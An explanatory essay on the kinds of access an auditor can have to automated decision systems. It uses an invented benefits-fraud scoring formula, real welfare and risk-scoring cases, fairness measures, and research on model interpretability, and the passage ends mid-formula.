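# Black-box, grey-box and white-box access to automated decision systems

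## The parts of an automated decision system and the people who examine it

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, decisions about people. Welfare offices use such systems to choose which claims to check, lenders use them to grant or refuse credit, and courts use them to estimate who will reoffend. Some are points tables that a clerk could work through on paper, while others are AI models with billions of internal numbers. A wrong output can deprive someone of income or liberty, so people other than the builders want to check them. An examiner is any person or body that does so, such as an auditor, a regulator, a court expert, a journalist or a researcher. An audit is a structured check against stated criteria.

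What an examiner can find depends a good deal on what the owner lets them see. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, grey-box access adds some of the internals, and white-box access covers the whole model. Understanding what each level leaves out requires knowing the parts of a system, which an example short enough to fit on one line can show.

### One decision from end to end

The system is invented. No office uses it, and its numbers come from no real data. A benefits office wants to find claimants whom it has overpaid, and for each claimant its computer works out

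z = −3 + 0.8M + 0.5A + 0.6L + 1.2(L × Y)

M is the number of appointments the claimant has missed. A is 1 if the claimant has recently moved and 0 if not. L is 1 for weak command of the official language, and Y is 1 for a claimant under 30; otherwise each is 0. The product L × Y is therefore 1 only for someone who is both under 30 and weak in the language. The total z can be any number, so the office converts it into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z), where e is the constant 2.718. It investigates everyone who scores 0.5 or more. (The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a real and far larger model for the same purpose.)

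For a claimant aged 26 who has missed two appointments, moved last month and speaks the language poorly, M = 2 and A, L and Y are all 1, so z = −3 + 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 0.9. The score is 1/(1 + 0.407), or about 0.71, and the office opens an investigation.

An examiner might first ask for the data behind those inputs. Somebody typed "two missed appointments" into a file, and that entry may be wrong or unfair. If the office posted the invitations to the old address, the move has raised the score twice, once through A and once through M, and nobody could discover this from the formula.

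Builders of real systems also need a second set of data, the past cases from which they derive the model. *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes the data used by France's family benefits offices (Caf), which pay 13.8 million households a month. The offices built their current risk score on 12,000 files that they had picked at random and checked. If they had used only files that staff already suspected, the model would have learned whom the staff suspect. An examiner can tell how the builders chose the files by seeing the training data, or even a truthful account of how they collected it.

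The next part is the input variables. The French builders excluded sex, address and nationality at the start and ended with 17 variables in one version of the model and 11 in another, which covers the period after the offices began to pre-fill income declarations. Several variables still reflect how poor a household is. In *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), La Quadrature du Net, one of 25 organisations asking a French court to ban the score, objects that a low income, unemployment or receipt of the minimum income benefit raises what it calls a suspicion score. Caf replies that most of its benefits depend on income, so the risk of overpayment does too. The list of variables is enough for both sides to have this argument, but it doesn't show how the variables combine. In the invented system, the list would be "missed appointments, recent move, language, age", which doesn't show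 that age counts only for people with weak language skills.

An examiner needs the model and its parameters for that. The model is the formula, and the parameters are the five numbers −3, 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.2. This type of formula is called logistic regression, and its parameters can be interpreted in terms of odds, meaning the score divided by one minus the score. One more missed appointment adds 0.8 to z, which multiplies the odds by e^0.8, about 2.2. Being under 30 with weak command of the language adds 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8 and multiplies the odds by about 6. The French offices publish their multipliers. In the 17-variable version, a household that receives more than €250 a month of the in-work benefit has 2.7 times the odds of a household that receives none, other things equal, and a file managed by a legal guardian has 0.3 times the odds of a file without a guardian.

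Even the full formula does not show what the builders set the model to predict. The French model's target is an overpayment of at least €600 that has run for at least six months, which was true of 18% of the files in the sample. The target does not include underpayments, although they make up a quarter of the sums that the offices' checks correct. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial of an American child protection tool whose target is a child's removal into foster care within two years. Removal is a proxy for maltreatment, which the agency cannot observe directly. Whether such a proxy is a good one is often the most important question about a system, and answering it takes documents and knowledge of the field.

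An examiner learns more from the score than from the decision. With a threshold of 0.5, claimants scoring 0.71 and 0.51 both face investigation, but a small correction to the file would spare only the second. Four missed appointments are enough by themselves to reach that threshold. Where to set it is a policy choice, since a lower threshold catches more overpayments but also leads to investigations of more people who did nothing wrong. The French offices have no fixed cut-off. They compute scores every month and give staff a list ranked from highest to lowest, so how far down the list staff get depends on how many checks they have time for.

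A person then decides whether to act on the system's output. French investigators may depart from the list, and for home visits they also plan a sensible route. In Grimon and Mills's trial, which covered 4,681 cases, teams of social workers could look at a risk score from 1 to 20 before deciding which reported families to investigate. They looked at the score in at least 73% of decisions but did not simply follow it. Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21% among children for whose cases the tool was available, while the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. Someone who had audited only the formula would not have predicted which families were investigated or the fall in admissions.

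A decision may count as automated even if a person makes the final choice. Minutes of the ethics committee at Caf from November 2025 record a warning that the score could legally count as an automated decision, despite the person in between, if it turns out to be decisive. Owners' descriptions of the human role need careful reading. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the British benefits department is testing a model that helps to select claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. A month earlier, a member of parliament had asked the department how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and with what results for different groups. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. Both statements can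 be true, because a model may pick a claim for an accuracy check and a member of staff may then refer it for investigation. An examiner would have to see both steps to know how much the model contributed.

The last part is the log, which records the inputs, the model version, the score and what the staff did. It is the natural place to look when a claimant disputes a decision months later. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, write about AI agents, but their questions about who could have altered a record and what it covers apply to any log. A tamper-proof record can still be incomplete. The paper cites a register of public web addresses in which 74 readings had stopped at exactly the measuring instrument's size limit, so a valid digital fingerprint covered only the first part of each page. The benefits office's log would be accurate but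 incomplete if it included only the claimants the office investigated, because it would omit people with equal scores whom the staff passed over.

### Who examines, and when

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) sorts auditors by who employs and pays them. An internal auditor works for the organisation. A hired auditor, which the paper calls "external", is an outside firm whose contract typically fixes the scope of the work. A third-party auditor is an outsider the organisation has not hired, such as a regulator, a journalist or a non-profit.

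The vocabulary varies, which causes confusion. Many authors distinguish first-, second- and third-party audits. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classifies audits, as Cen and Alur do, by whether the auditor has a contract with the developer. Under the older convention that *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes, a second party can also be the customer, such as a city that tests a scoring tool before buying it. Work by journalists and academics does not usually count as an audit under that convention.

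Examiners with more access to a system tend to be less independent of its owner. An internal team can usually inspect the whole system, but it reports to the managers whose system it checks. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests that "evaluation" is a better word than "audit" when the product team does the checking. Ghanem and Al-Bander put independence on a four-step scale: self-review, review by a second team in the same reporting line, review by a separate organisation that the owner pays, and review by an organisation that somebody else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access. They place most current third-party algorithm audits on the third step, which makes them hired audits by Cen and Alur's definition. For the largest AI models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties and observe a cooling-off period when they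 move between industry and auditing.

Outsiders, by contrast, often have too little access to the system. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) found that most audits of public sector algorithms had worked from samples of inputs and outputs, and very few had full access. Outsiders do sometimes obtain internal evidence. La Quadrature du Net reports that its coalition obtained, and submitted to the court, a 2025 study in which the French fund itself recognised that the score had discriminatory effects.

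The timing of an audit also matters. An audit before deployment can stop a bad system before it affects anyone and can use fictional claimants to test situations that have not yet arisen, but it cannot show what staff will do with the scores. The French offices acknowledge that their own pre-launch analysis has this limit, and they plan to track which high-scoring files remain unchecked after several months.

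An audit of past decisions examines what happened to real people, including staff. It may need little information. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the tax administration's fraud detection for childcare allowances using only tables of right and wrong predictions for each group. As Zaccour and colleagues recount, the institute could not query the model, yet its analysis served in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination. The drawback of such an audit is that the harm has already happened, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) adds that repairs may then come late while the harm spreads. Some laws require audits both before and during use. New York City, for example, requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools before first use and again every year.

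### Two measures of unequal treatment

Many of these audits compare groups, and two measures are common. Suppose the invented office looks back at 100 claimants under 30 and 100 older ones, and knows which of them it had overpaid. A claimant is "flagged" if their score is 0.5 or more. These counts are also invented.

| | Under 30 | 30 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid, and flagged | 14 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
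| Not overpaid, but flagged | 16 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| All flagged | 30 of 100 | 18 of 100 |

Statistical parity difference is the share of one group that the system flags minus the share of the other. Here it is 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12. Zero would mean that the system flags both groups at the same rate.

Average odds difference compares how the system treats people in each group whose true situation is the same. The false positive rate is the share flagged among people the office had not overpaid. It is 16/80 = 0.20 for the young and 8/80 = 0.10 for the older, a gap of 0.10. The true positive rate is the share flagged among people the office had overpaid. It is 14/20 = 0.70 for the young and 10/20 = 0.50 for the older, a gap of 0.20. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), a software toolkit for such tests, defines average odds difference as the mean of the two gaps, so here it is (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15. Gaps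 with opposite signs can cancel out. If they were +0.10 and −0.10, the result would be zero, although the system would be wrongly flagging one group more often than the other and rightly flagging it less often.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose the office had overpaid 40 of the 100 young claimants and 20 of the 100 older ones, and the system flagged 70% of the overpaid and 10% of the rest in both groups. Average odds difference is then zero, but statistical parity difference is again 0.12, because the system flags 28 + 6 = 34 young claimants and 14 + 8 = 22 older ones. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that a system can fully satisfy both kinds of fairness only if the true rates in the groups are equal or its decisions are random. An examiner therefore has to choose between the measures and should explain the choice. Zaccour and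 colleagues used statistical parity for a model that predicts reoffending because the "truth" is partly a record of whom the police re-arrest, which reflects a history of racial bias.

Calculating statistical parity difference requires only the decisions and each person's group. Average odds difference also requires the true outcome for people the system did not flag, which a benefits office normally learns only by checking them. The French offices can calculate it because they check 6,000 randomly chosen files every year.

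Both figures are unreliable when they come from a small sample. In simulations by Zaccour and colleagues with a true statistical parity difference of −0.07, the estimate had the wrong sign in more than a tenth of samples of 1,000 people and a quarter of samples of 500, so an auditor would have named the wrong group as disadvantaged. Even without sampling error, the sign can be misread, because it depends on which group comes first and which outcome counts as positive. Zaccour and colleagues read a negative value as a disadvantage for Black defendants, whereas in the example above a positive value means that the system flags the young more often.

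## What black-box, grey-box and white-box access mean

Engineers used the term "black box" long before anyone audited an algorithm. During the Second World War, radar researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put amplifiers, receivers and filters into black-speckled cases, and "black box" came to mean a component that people can use knowing only its inputs and outputs. In 1956, the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby described an extreme case in which someone finds a sealed device of alien origin, flips its switches and records what happens. With a long enough record, the finder can predict what the device will do but still not know its mechanism. The mathematician Norbert Wiener later used "white box" for the opposite, a system built to a known plan.

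Ashby stressed that the finder can never know more than the record contains. This matters because, as the mathematician Claude Shannon had shown, indefinitely many different circuits can behave identically from the outside. Different formulas could likewise produce the same decisions at the invented benefits office, which investigates everyone who scores 0.5 or more, meaning everyone whose total z is zero or more. If the office doubled all five parameters, every z would double but none would change sign, so the office would investigate exactly the same people. Someone who saw only the decisions couldn't tell the two formulas apart, but someone who saw the scores could, because the 26-year-old claimant's score would rise from 0.71 to 0.86.

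Software testers adopted these terms. In black-box testing, they check a program against its specification without looking at the code. In white-box testing, they read the code and choose inputs that make each path through it run. Grey-box testers know part of the structure, for example from design documents. White-box testing can miss a function that the programmers forgot to write, because it exercises the code that exists. Software testers can often open the source code, so they can choose which method to use, but an examiner of a decision system is usually limited to the access the owner gives.

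### Five kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) extends the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box to AI audits and adds two more.

Cen and Alur define black-box access as an examiner's ability to design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. They compare this to crash-testing a car. In the same comparison, having the weights is like also being able to inspect every component of the car.

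White-box access is full access to the system. For a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple calculations, this includes the weights, the activations, the gradients and the ability to fine-tune. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output. A gradient measures how much the output changes relative to a small change in an input or a parameter. In the benefits formula, the gradient of z with respect to missed appointments is 0.8. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters by training it further on new data.

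Grey-box access lies in between and gives a limited view of the internals. An examiner might see some of the activations, or the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next word. Casper and colleagues describe many shades of grey, because owners can reveal more or less. One very light shade, which they call "de facto white-box" access, lets the examiner run any process on the model, but only indirectly and without being able to copy the parameters. In their comparison of audit techniques, the inability to copy is the only difference from white-box access.

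Outside-the-box access is access to information about how the system was built and is used. It can include the method, source code, documentation, training data, hyperparameters (settings the builders choose before training), internal test results and deployment details. The level of detail varies greatly. For example, a model card, which is a short summary of a model, gives an examiner much less information than the full records of training and testing.

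| Access | What the examiner holds | In the invented benefits office | In a large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Claimants' details and the decision to investigate or not | Prompts and replies |
| Grey-box | Some internals as well | The score of 0.71, or the list of input variables | Probabilities of the next word, some activations |
| De facto white-box | Use of the whole model, but no copy | Calculations with the formula on the office's computer (a weak safeguard, since anyone can memorise five numbers) | Any analysis of the weights, which stay with the owner |
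| White-box | The whole model, including its parameters | −3, 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.2, and how they combine | A copy of all the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Material about how people built and use the system | The past cases, the reasons for the threshold, the instructions to staff | Training data, development code, internal test results |

Grey-box access includes black-box access, and white-box access includes both, but outside-the-box access is separate. An examiner may have all of a model's weights but no information about its training data, or have extensive documentation but no way to query the system. The researchers who audited the Austrian employment service's algorithm for jobseekers had documents but could not query the system. *Addressing the regulatory gap* recounts that they had to reconstruct how it worked from those documents and could not verify that they were accurate.

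### Where authors draw the lines differently

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, write about investigations after something has gone wrong. For them, a grey-box investigator has what they call the deployment surface, but not the weights or the training data. This definition has little to do with probabilities or activations. The deployment surface includes the logs, the records of which tools an AI agent used, and the system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator gives a language model before any user writes to it. Their typical grey-box investigator is a company that uses another company's model. Such a company may have a complete log of every conversation without seeing any activations. Under the definitions of Casper and colleagues, most of what it holds would be outside-the-box material.

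The kind of access someone needs depends on their purpose. To reconstruct an incident, they need to know what the system did on a certain day, which the logs may show. Access to the model's internals is more useful for finding a hidden weakness.

Even authors who start from similar definitions classify some items differently. Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists this reasoning as grey-box, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list it as black-box. Both positions are defensible, since the model outputs the reasoning as text but owners often withhold it from users. Fine-tuning is even harder to classify. Casper and colleagues call it white-box, while *Frontier AI Auditing* lists it as outside-the-box. Charnock and colleagues call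 it grey-box when examiners only supply their own data, and white-box when they also set the training objective.

Charnock and colleagues avoid part of the problem by describing access to the model and information about the model on two separate scales, which they then combine into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. They count the system prompt and the make-up of the training data as information, which is close to keeping outside-the-box access separate.

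*Addressing the regulatory gap* uses a longer ladder, which its authors take from earlier work by Koshiyama and colleagues. Akula and Garibay (2021), in *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms*, describe the same seven steps:

1. Process access: the examiner cannot use the model at all and works through checklists and documents.
2. Model access, or "black-box": the examiner can query the model with made-up inputs.
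3. Input access: the examiner also has the real inputs that the builders used for training and testing.
4. Outcome access, or "grey-box": the examiner also knows what actually happened in those cases.
5. Parameter control: the examiner can change the model's settings and refit it, without knowing what type of model it is.
6. Access to the learning goal: the examiner also knows what the builders trained the model to achieve.
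7. White-box access: the examiner has everything, including the model's type and structure.

On this ladder, an examiner moves from black-box to grey-box access by getting data rather than by seeing inside the model. That suits a fairness audit, where the examiner often lacks true outcomes most. But it also means that nobody can have full outcome access to a hiring tool, even if the owner shares all its data, because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

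It can also be hard to tell which level of access a real audit had. *Addressing the regulatory gap* reports that the news organisation ProPublica had access to the model, the training data and the outcomes when it investigated COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict who will be arrested again. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a conflicting account, in which COMPAS is proprietary and ProPublica built its own model to approximate it.

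The next table shows where the authors put five kinds of material. An empty cell means that none of them puts the material there.

| Material | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box | Outside-the-box, or separate from the colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's written reasoning | Charnock and colleagues | *Frontier AI Auditing* | | |
| Logs and other deployment details | | Dehghantanha and Homayoun | | Casper and colleagues; *Frontier AI Auditing*; Charnock and colleagues |
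| Fine-tuning on the examiner's own data | | Charnock and colleagues | Casper and colleagues | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
| Development code | | | Cen and Alur; Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Casper and colleagues; *Frontier AI Auditing* |
| Training data | | *Addressing the regulatory gap* | Dehghantanha and Homayoun; Akula and Garibay | Casper and colleagues; *Frontier AI Auditing*; Charnock and colleagues; Cen and Alur |

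### The definitions used from here on

From here on the terms follow Casper and colleagues, whose typology Zaccour and colleagues also use to describe algorithm audits. There are two adjustments.

Logs and system prompts count as grey-box because they belong to the running system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also classify them this way. If the benefits office's log contains the score of 0.71, an examiner who reads it there learns the same thing as one who sees it on the screen when the computer produces it, so it would be strange to classify their access differently. Documents about how people built, tested and introduced the system remain outside-the-box.

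An examiner who has a sample of real inputs and outputs but cannot choose the inputs also has black-box access, though a weaker form of it. Cen and Alur count observing the ratings that a hiring algorithm gives to applicants as black-box access. Being able to send queries matters because the examiner can then change one detail of an application and keep everything else the same.

White-box access does not include training data or development code, because neither is enough to establish how the model in use behaves. Cen and Alur point out that the same training data can produce many models, which may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Code without the model's parameters is similarly limited. When the social network X published the structure of its recommendation system without the parameters, readers learned that about half of the posts a user sees come from accounts they follow,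 but could not work out how the system would treat a given post.

The other reason is that owners often release one without the other, as the makers of open-weight models do when they let anyone download the weights. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) names Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek as examples of partial openness. A researcher with enough computing power has white-box access to all three without needing anyone's permission. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used such access to try to detect lies in the replies of four open-weight models from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the largest of which has 72 billion parameters. They started with the text of a reply, then added the probabilities of its words, and then added the network's hidden layers one at a time, from the output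 back towards the input.

The companies behind these models have not published the training data. Researchers can trace how a model arrives at a reply, but they cannot check whether the training data included a test question, which the model might then answer correctly from recall alone. They also cannot count how often a minority group appears in the data. If white-box access required the training data, nobody outside the companies would have white-box access to any of these models, even though outsiders can freely inspect, copy and retrain them.

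Under the narrower definition, "white-box" access sounds more complete than it is. An examiner with white-box access to the benefits formula still doesn't know whether the office derived it from randomly chosen files or from files that staff already suspected. An audit report should therefore state both the type of access and what outside-the-box material the examiner had.

### One system, several colours

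The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box describe what a particular examiner may see, so the same system can be in different categories for different examiners. In the scheme of Vadlamani and colleagues, the owner's internal teams typically have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, and regulators have either. Independent researchers, civil society groups and users have black-box access.

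These are only tendencies. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe the typical black-box investigator as an outside regulator called in after an incident, whereas Vadlamani and colleagues expect regulators to see at least some internals. Both can be right, because a regulator may have strong powers over one company and none over another. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore define access by what the investigator can obtain, not by the investigator's role. They also call the three categories "idealized access postures", since a real investigator may have the weights without the training data, or the logs without the system prompt.

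An examiner can have different levels of access to different parts of one system. *Addressing the regulatory gap* notes that a decision system may consist of several models and a complex decision function. Suppose that the benefits office bought a language model from a company to read claimants' letters and fill in L, the variable for weak command of the language. The office would have white-box access to its own formula but black-box access to the language model, which only the company could inspect. If the office told an auditor everything it knew, the auditor could explain exactly how L affects the score but not why the language model had set L to 1.

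### Open does not mean understandable

Whether an examiner has access to a model is also independent of whether people can understand it. An examiner may be able to inspect every part of a model and still be unable to explain how it reaches its outputs, or may have no access to a model that anyone could easily follow. Rudin uses "black box" both for a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend and for one that is proprietary.

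| | A person can follow it | A person cannot follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **The examiner may look inside** | A published points table | A neural network that anyone can download |
| **The examiner may not look inside** | A secret points table | A company's unreleased neural network |

The French family benefits offices' score belongs near the top left because the offices publish its variables and multipliers. A rule list that Rudin discusses belongs there too. It predicts re-arrest with three if-then rules about age and the number of past crimes, and it is as accurate as COMPAS.

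COMPAS is in the bottom row, but outsiders cannot be sure of its column without seeing the formula. Rudin reports that it uses more than 130 factors and seems to be nonlinear, meaning that it does more than add up weighted inputs. A secret model may be complicated, but it may also be so simple that customers would stop paying for it if they saw it.

A system's position in the table also determines what disclosure can achieve. If a court ordered the owner of a secret points table to hand it over, the claimant's lawyer could quickly work out the score by hand. The same order against the owner of a large neural network would produce billions of numbers. Experts could do a great deal with them, but the claimant would not yet have an explanation.

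In machine learning, these terms often refer only to whether people can understand a model. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines interpretability as the ability to explain something in terms a human understands. It accepts a black box when little depends on the answer, for example when a program only has to detect whether a picture shows a cat. It does not consider whether anyone may inspect that program. In this usage, a "white-box" model is one simple enough to read.

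The same system can therefore be a black box in one sense and a white box in the other. Everyone has white-box access to Llama 4, for example, even though it is a black-box model. If a points table is kept secret, the public has at best black-box access to it, although the table itself is a white-box model. A lender who advertises a "white-box model" may mean only that its own staff can read it, so an applicant would have to ask whether anyone else is allowed to.

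## Opacity that comes from complexity

Burrell (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in *How the machine thinks*. A company or state may deliberately keep a system secret, the person examining it may lack technical training, or the system may be hard for anyone to follow because of how machine learning works and the scale at which people use it. Burrell argues that the remedy depends on the form.

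### Lack of training

Someone who has never seen the expression e^−z cannot use the invented benefits office's formula, even though it fits on one line. Program code is even harder to understand. Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a commentary on Burrell's article, quotes her remark that writing for a computer demands "a special exactness, formality and completeness" that human language does not. Nobody has a reason to want this form of opacity. The commentary suggests reducing it by teaching programming in schools and training journalists to explain technical matters.

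A claimant could also hire an expert, but *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that people who check only the decisions made about them cannot discover discrimination, because it shows up only when someone compares the decisions about many people.

### What source code leaves out

Even experts can miss serious errors in code they are able to read. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk. The code was public and the mistake was a common one, but it passed expert review and went unnoticed for two years. Commercial tools designed to find this type of error also missed it. Reading the code also doesn't show how a program interacts with its surroundings. For example, programs that draw random samples often use the time of day as a starting value, so the same code may pick different people a minute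 later. Kroll and colleagues still consider reading code useful within limits, because it can show what kinds of input a program takes and where its behaviour changes, which helps an examiner choose tests.

Machine learning poses a more basic difficulty, because the code contains only a method for finding a rule, and the rule itself comes from the data. Suppose the benefits office fits a logistic regression with a single input, whether the claimant has recently moved. The method divides the odds of overpayment among people who moved by the odds among people who didn't, and sets the parameter to the natural logarithm of that ratio. If the office had overpaid 40 of 100 movers and 20 of 100 others, the odds are 40/60 and 20/80, the ratio is 2.67 and the parameter is 0.98. If it had overpaid only 25 of the movers, the parameter would be 0.29. The code is identical in both cases, so someone who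 reads it learns that the office used logistic regression, but not whether moving house nearly triples a claimant's odds of overpayment or raises them by a third.

Kroll and colleagues conclude that publishing code is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. They want builders instead to design systems that can prove they applied an announced rule to everyone. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that such technical tools cannot rule out bias either, because its causes often lie in broader social processes.

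### From a points table to a neural network

An examiner with white-box access has the model and its parameters, which make up the decision rule. How much of that rule the examiner can follow depends on the type of model.

The easiest type of model to understand is a points table. Rudin reproduces one with five lines that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release from prison. For example, it adds a point if the person is 18 to 24 at release and subtracts one if they are 40 or older. Someone whose record earns one point has a predicted risk of 73.1% if released at 22 (two points) and 26.9% if released at 45 (no points). A reader can work out any case by hand and see at once what would change the result.

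A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. The benefits office's formula gives exactly the same decisions as this small tree:

- If the claimant's command of the language is not weak, investigate after four missed appointments.
- If it is weak and the claimant is 30 or over, investigate after three.
- If it is weak and the claimant is under 30 and has not recently moved, investigate after two.
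- If it is weak and the claimant is under 30 and has recently moved, investigate after one.

The tree shows that having recently moved changes the decision only for claimants who are under 30 and have weak command of the language. The formula adds 0.5 for everyone who has recently moved, but for all other claimants this is never enough to bring a negative total up to zero. This is hard to see in the five parameters because the effect of one input depends on the values of the others.

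The number of possible interactions of this kind grows quickly with the number of inputs. A model with 17 inputs has 136 possible pairs, and a model with 130 has 8,385 pairs and 357,760 groups of three. A decision tree 20 questions deep can have more than a million endpoints. A reader can still trace a single claimant through 20 answers, but cannot survey the whole tree to find out who else it would flag.

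Many systems add up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. The builders fit one small tree to past cases, then fit each new tree to the errors that remain. Each tree gives a claimant a number, and the claimant's score is the sum of these numbers (the Rotterdam model had 500 trees). A patient reader could list all the numbers for one claimant. But missed appointments may appear in 200 of the trees, raising the score in some and lowering it in others, depending on the answers to other questions. To find out what one more missed appointment would do, the reader has to recalculate the whole sum, and the result may be different for the next claimant.

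The model is hard to follow mainly because its trees combine inputs, not because there are so many of them. If each tree could use only one input, all the trees that use missed appointments could be merged into a single curve, and the whole model would be one curve per input. A reader could follow that however many trees there were.

A neural network combines inputs at every step. Each of its units, called neurons, multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative results with zero. The next layer of neurons does the same with the results. A neuron that computed L + Y − 1 and replaced negative results with zero would output 1 for a claimant under 30 with weak command of the language and 0 for everyone else, which is the product L × Y in the benefits formula. However, the neuron would have no label, and in a trained network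 this calculation would probably be spread across many neurons, each with weights like 0.83 or −0.27 and each also used in other calculations. A neuron's position within its layer means nothing either, because ten neurons can be arranged in 3,628,800 different orders without changing the network's outputs, as long as their connections move with them.

An examiner with white-box access to such a network can exactly reproduce the calculation that flagged a claimant. But the calculation is a long list of multiplications, and no single number in it represents "young" or "recently moved". Programmers cannot explain the decision either, because nobody wrote the rule behind it.

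### Experiments with people who could see inside

Even a readable model does not always help the people who use it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 participants and registered their hypotheses in advance. In the first, 1,250 people estimated New York apartment prices, most with help from a model that added up weighted inputs. The model used either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants could see the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. Since the predictions were the same across these groups, any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

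Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. Those who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people with an eight-input black box followed theirs, even though the model was on average more accurate than they were.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Because the model added $350,000 per bathroom, it priced this apartment $700,000 above an otherwise identical one with one bathroom. Participants who could see the weights corrected this overpricing less than those who could not. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's prediction, but those who saw the weights made worse estimates.

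The second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and showing the weights no longer did any harm. In the fourth, with 800 people, showing the weights did harm again, except among those who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload keeps people who are busy with the weights from noticing that the apartment is odd.

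These participants were in the position of a caseworker, who handles one case after another. The same research gives some support to transparency for an examiner, who studies the model itself. The researchers looked at the model's weights, noticed that the one for bathrooms was large, and used this to design their trick apartment. They remark that this kind of analysis would have been harder with a black box.

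More recent experiments have not found a large benefit for users either. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), which had 280 participants, people who saw a white-box version of a model made slightly smaller errors than people who saw a black box, but the difference may be due to chance (p = 0.09). In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants had to detect lies. Those who received predictions from a model that was right 90% of the time were right only 76% of the time. Even with information about the model's accuracy and confidence, participants and the model together did no better than the model alone.

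Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, come closer to an examiner's task, because they asked people where a model fails. They trained a model of bicycle rentals on too little data to make it produce implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong winds. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which lets people see a curve for each input. The 42 participants knew that the model was flawed, and their own forecasts were off by 99 rentals on average, against 121 for the model. But when asked to pick the input range where the model was most wrong, they chose correctly only 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The study is small and preliminary. It also had no group without the curves, so participants may have beaten the model because they already knew that few people like cycling in strong winds.

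These experiments suggest that an owner should not count on staff to catch a model's mistakes, even when they can see inside it. None of the experiments tested professional auditors, who have more training and usually more time.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, builders should use models that people can read instead of building a black box and explaining it afterwards. Such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that approximates the first. The simpler model cannot match the original in every case, because if it did, it could replace the original. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing that it is wrong.

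Rudin also blames complexity for errors in everyday use. Staff who calculate a COMPAS score have to enter more than 130 factors. If they mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). The score also does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and judges are supposed to allow for that themselves. Rudin thinks many judges may not know this, but they could see it if the model were readable.

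Rudin calls it a myth that simple models are less accurate than complex ones, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the models mattered more, because it let the team find and correct mistakes in the data. In 2018, a credit-scoring contest asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. A readable model performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

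Her theoretical explanation is that a limited amount of data usually fits many different models almost equally well. If there are enough of them and they are varied enough, at least one is probably simple. This is an argument about likelihood, so it doesn't guarantee a simple model for any particular problem. Finding one can also be hard. The method that produced the three-rule list for predicting re-arrest looks for the list with the smallest value of

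share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

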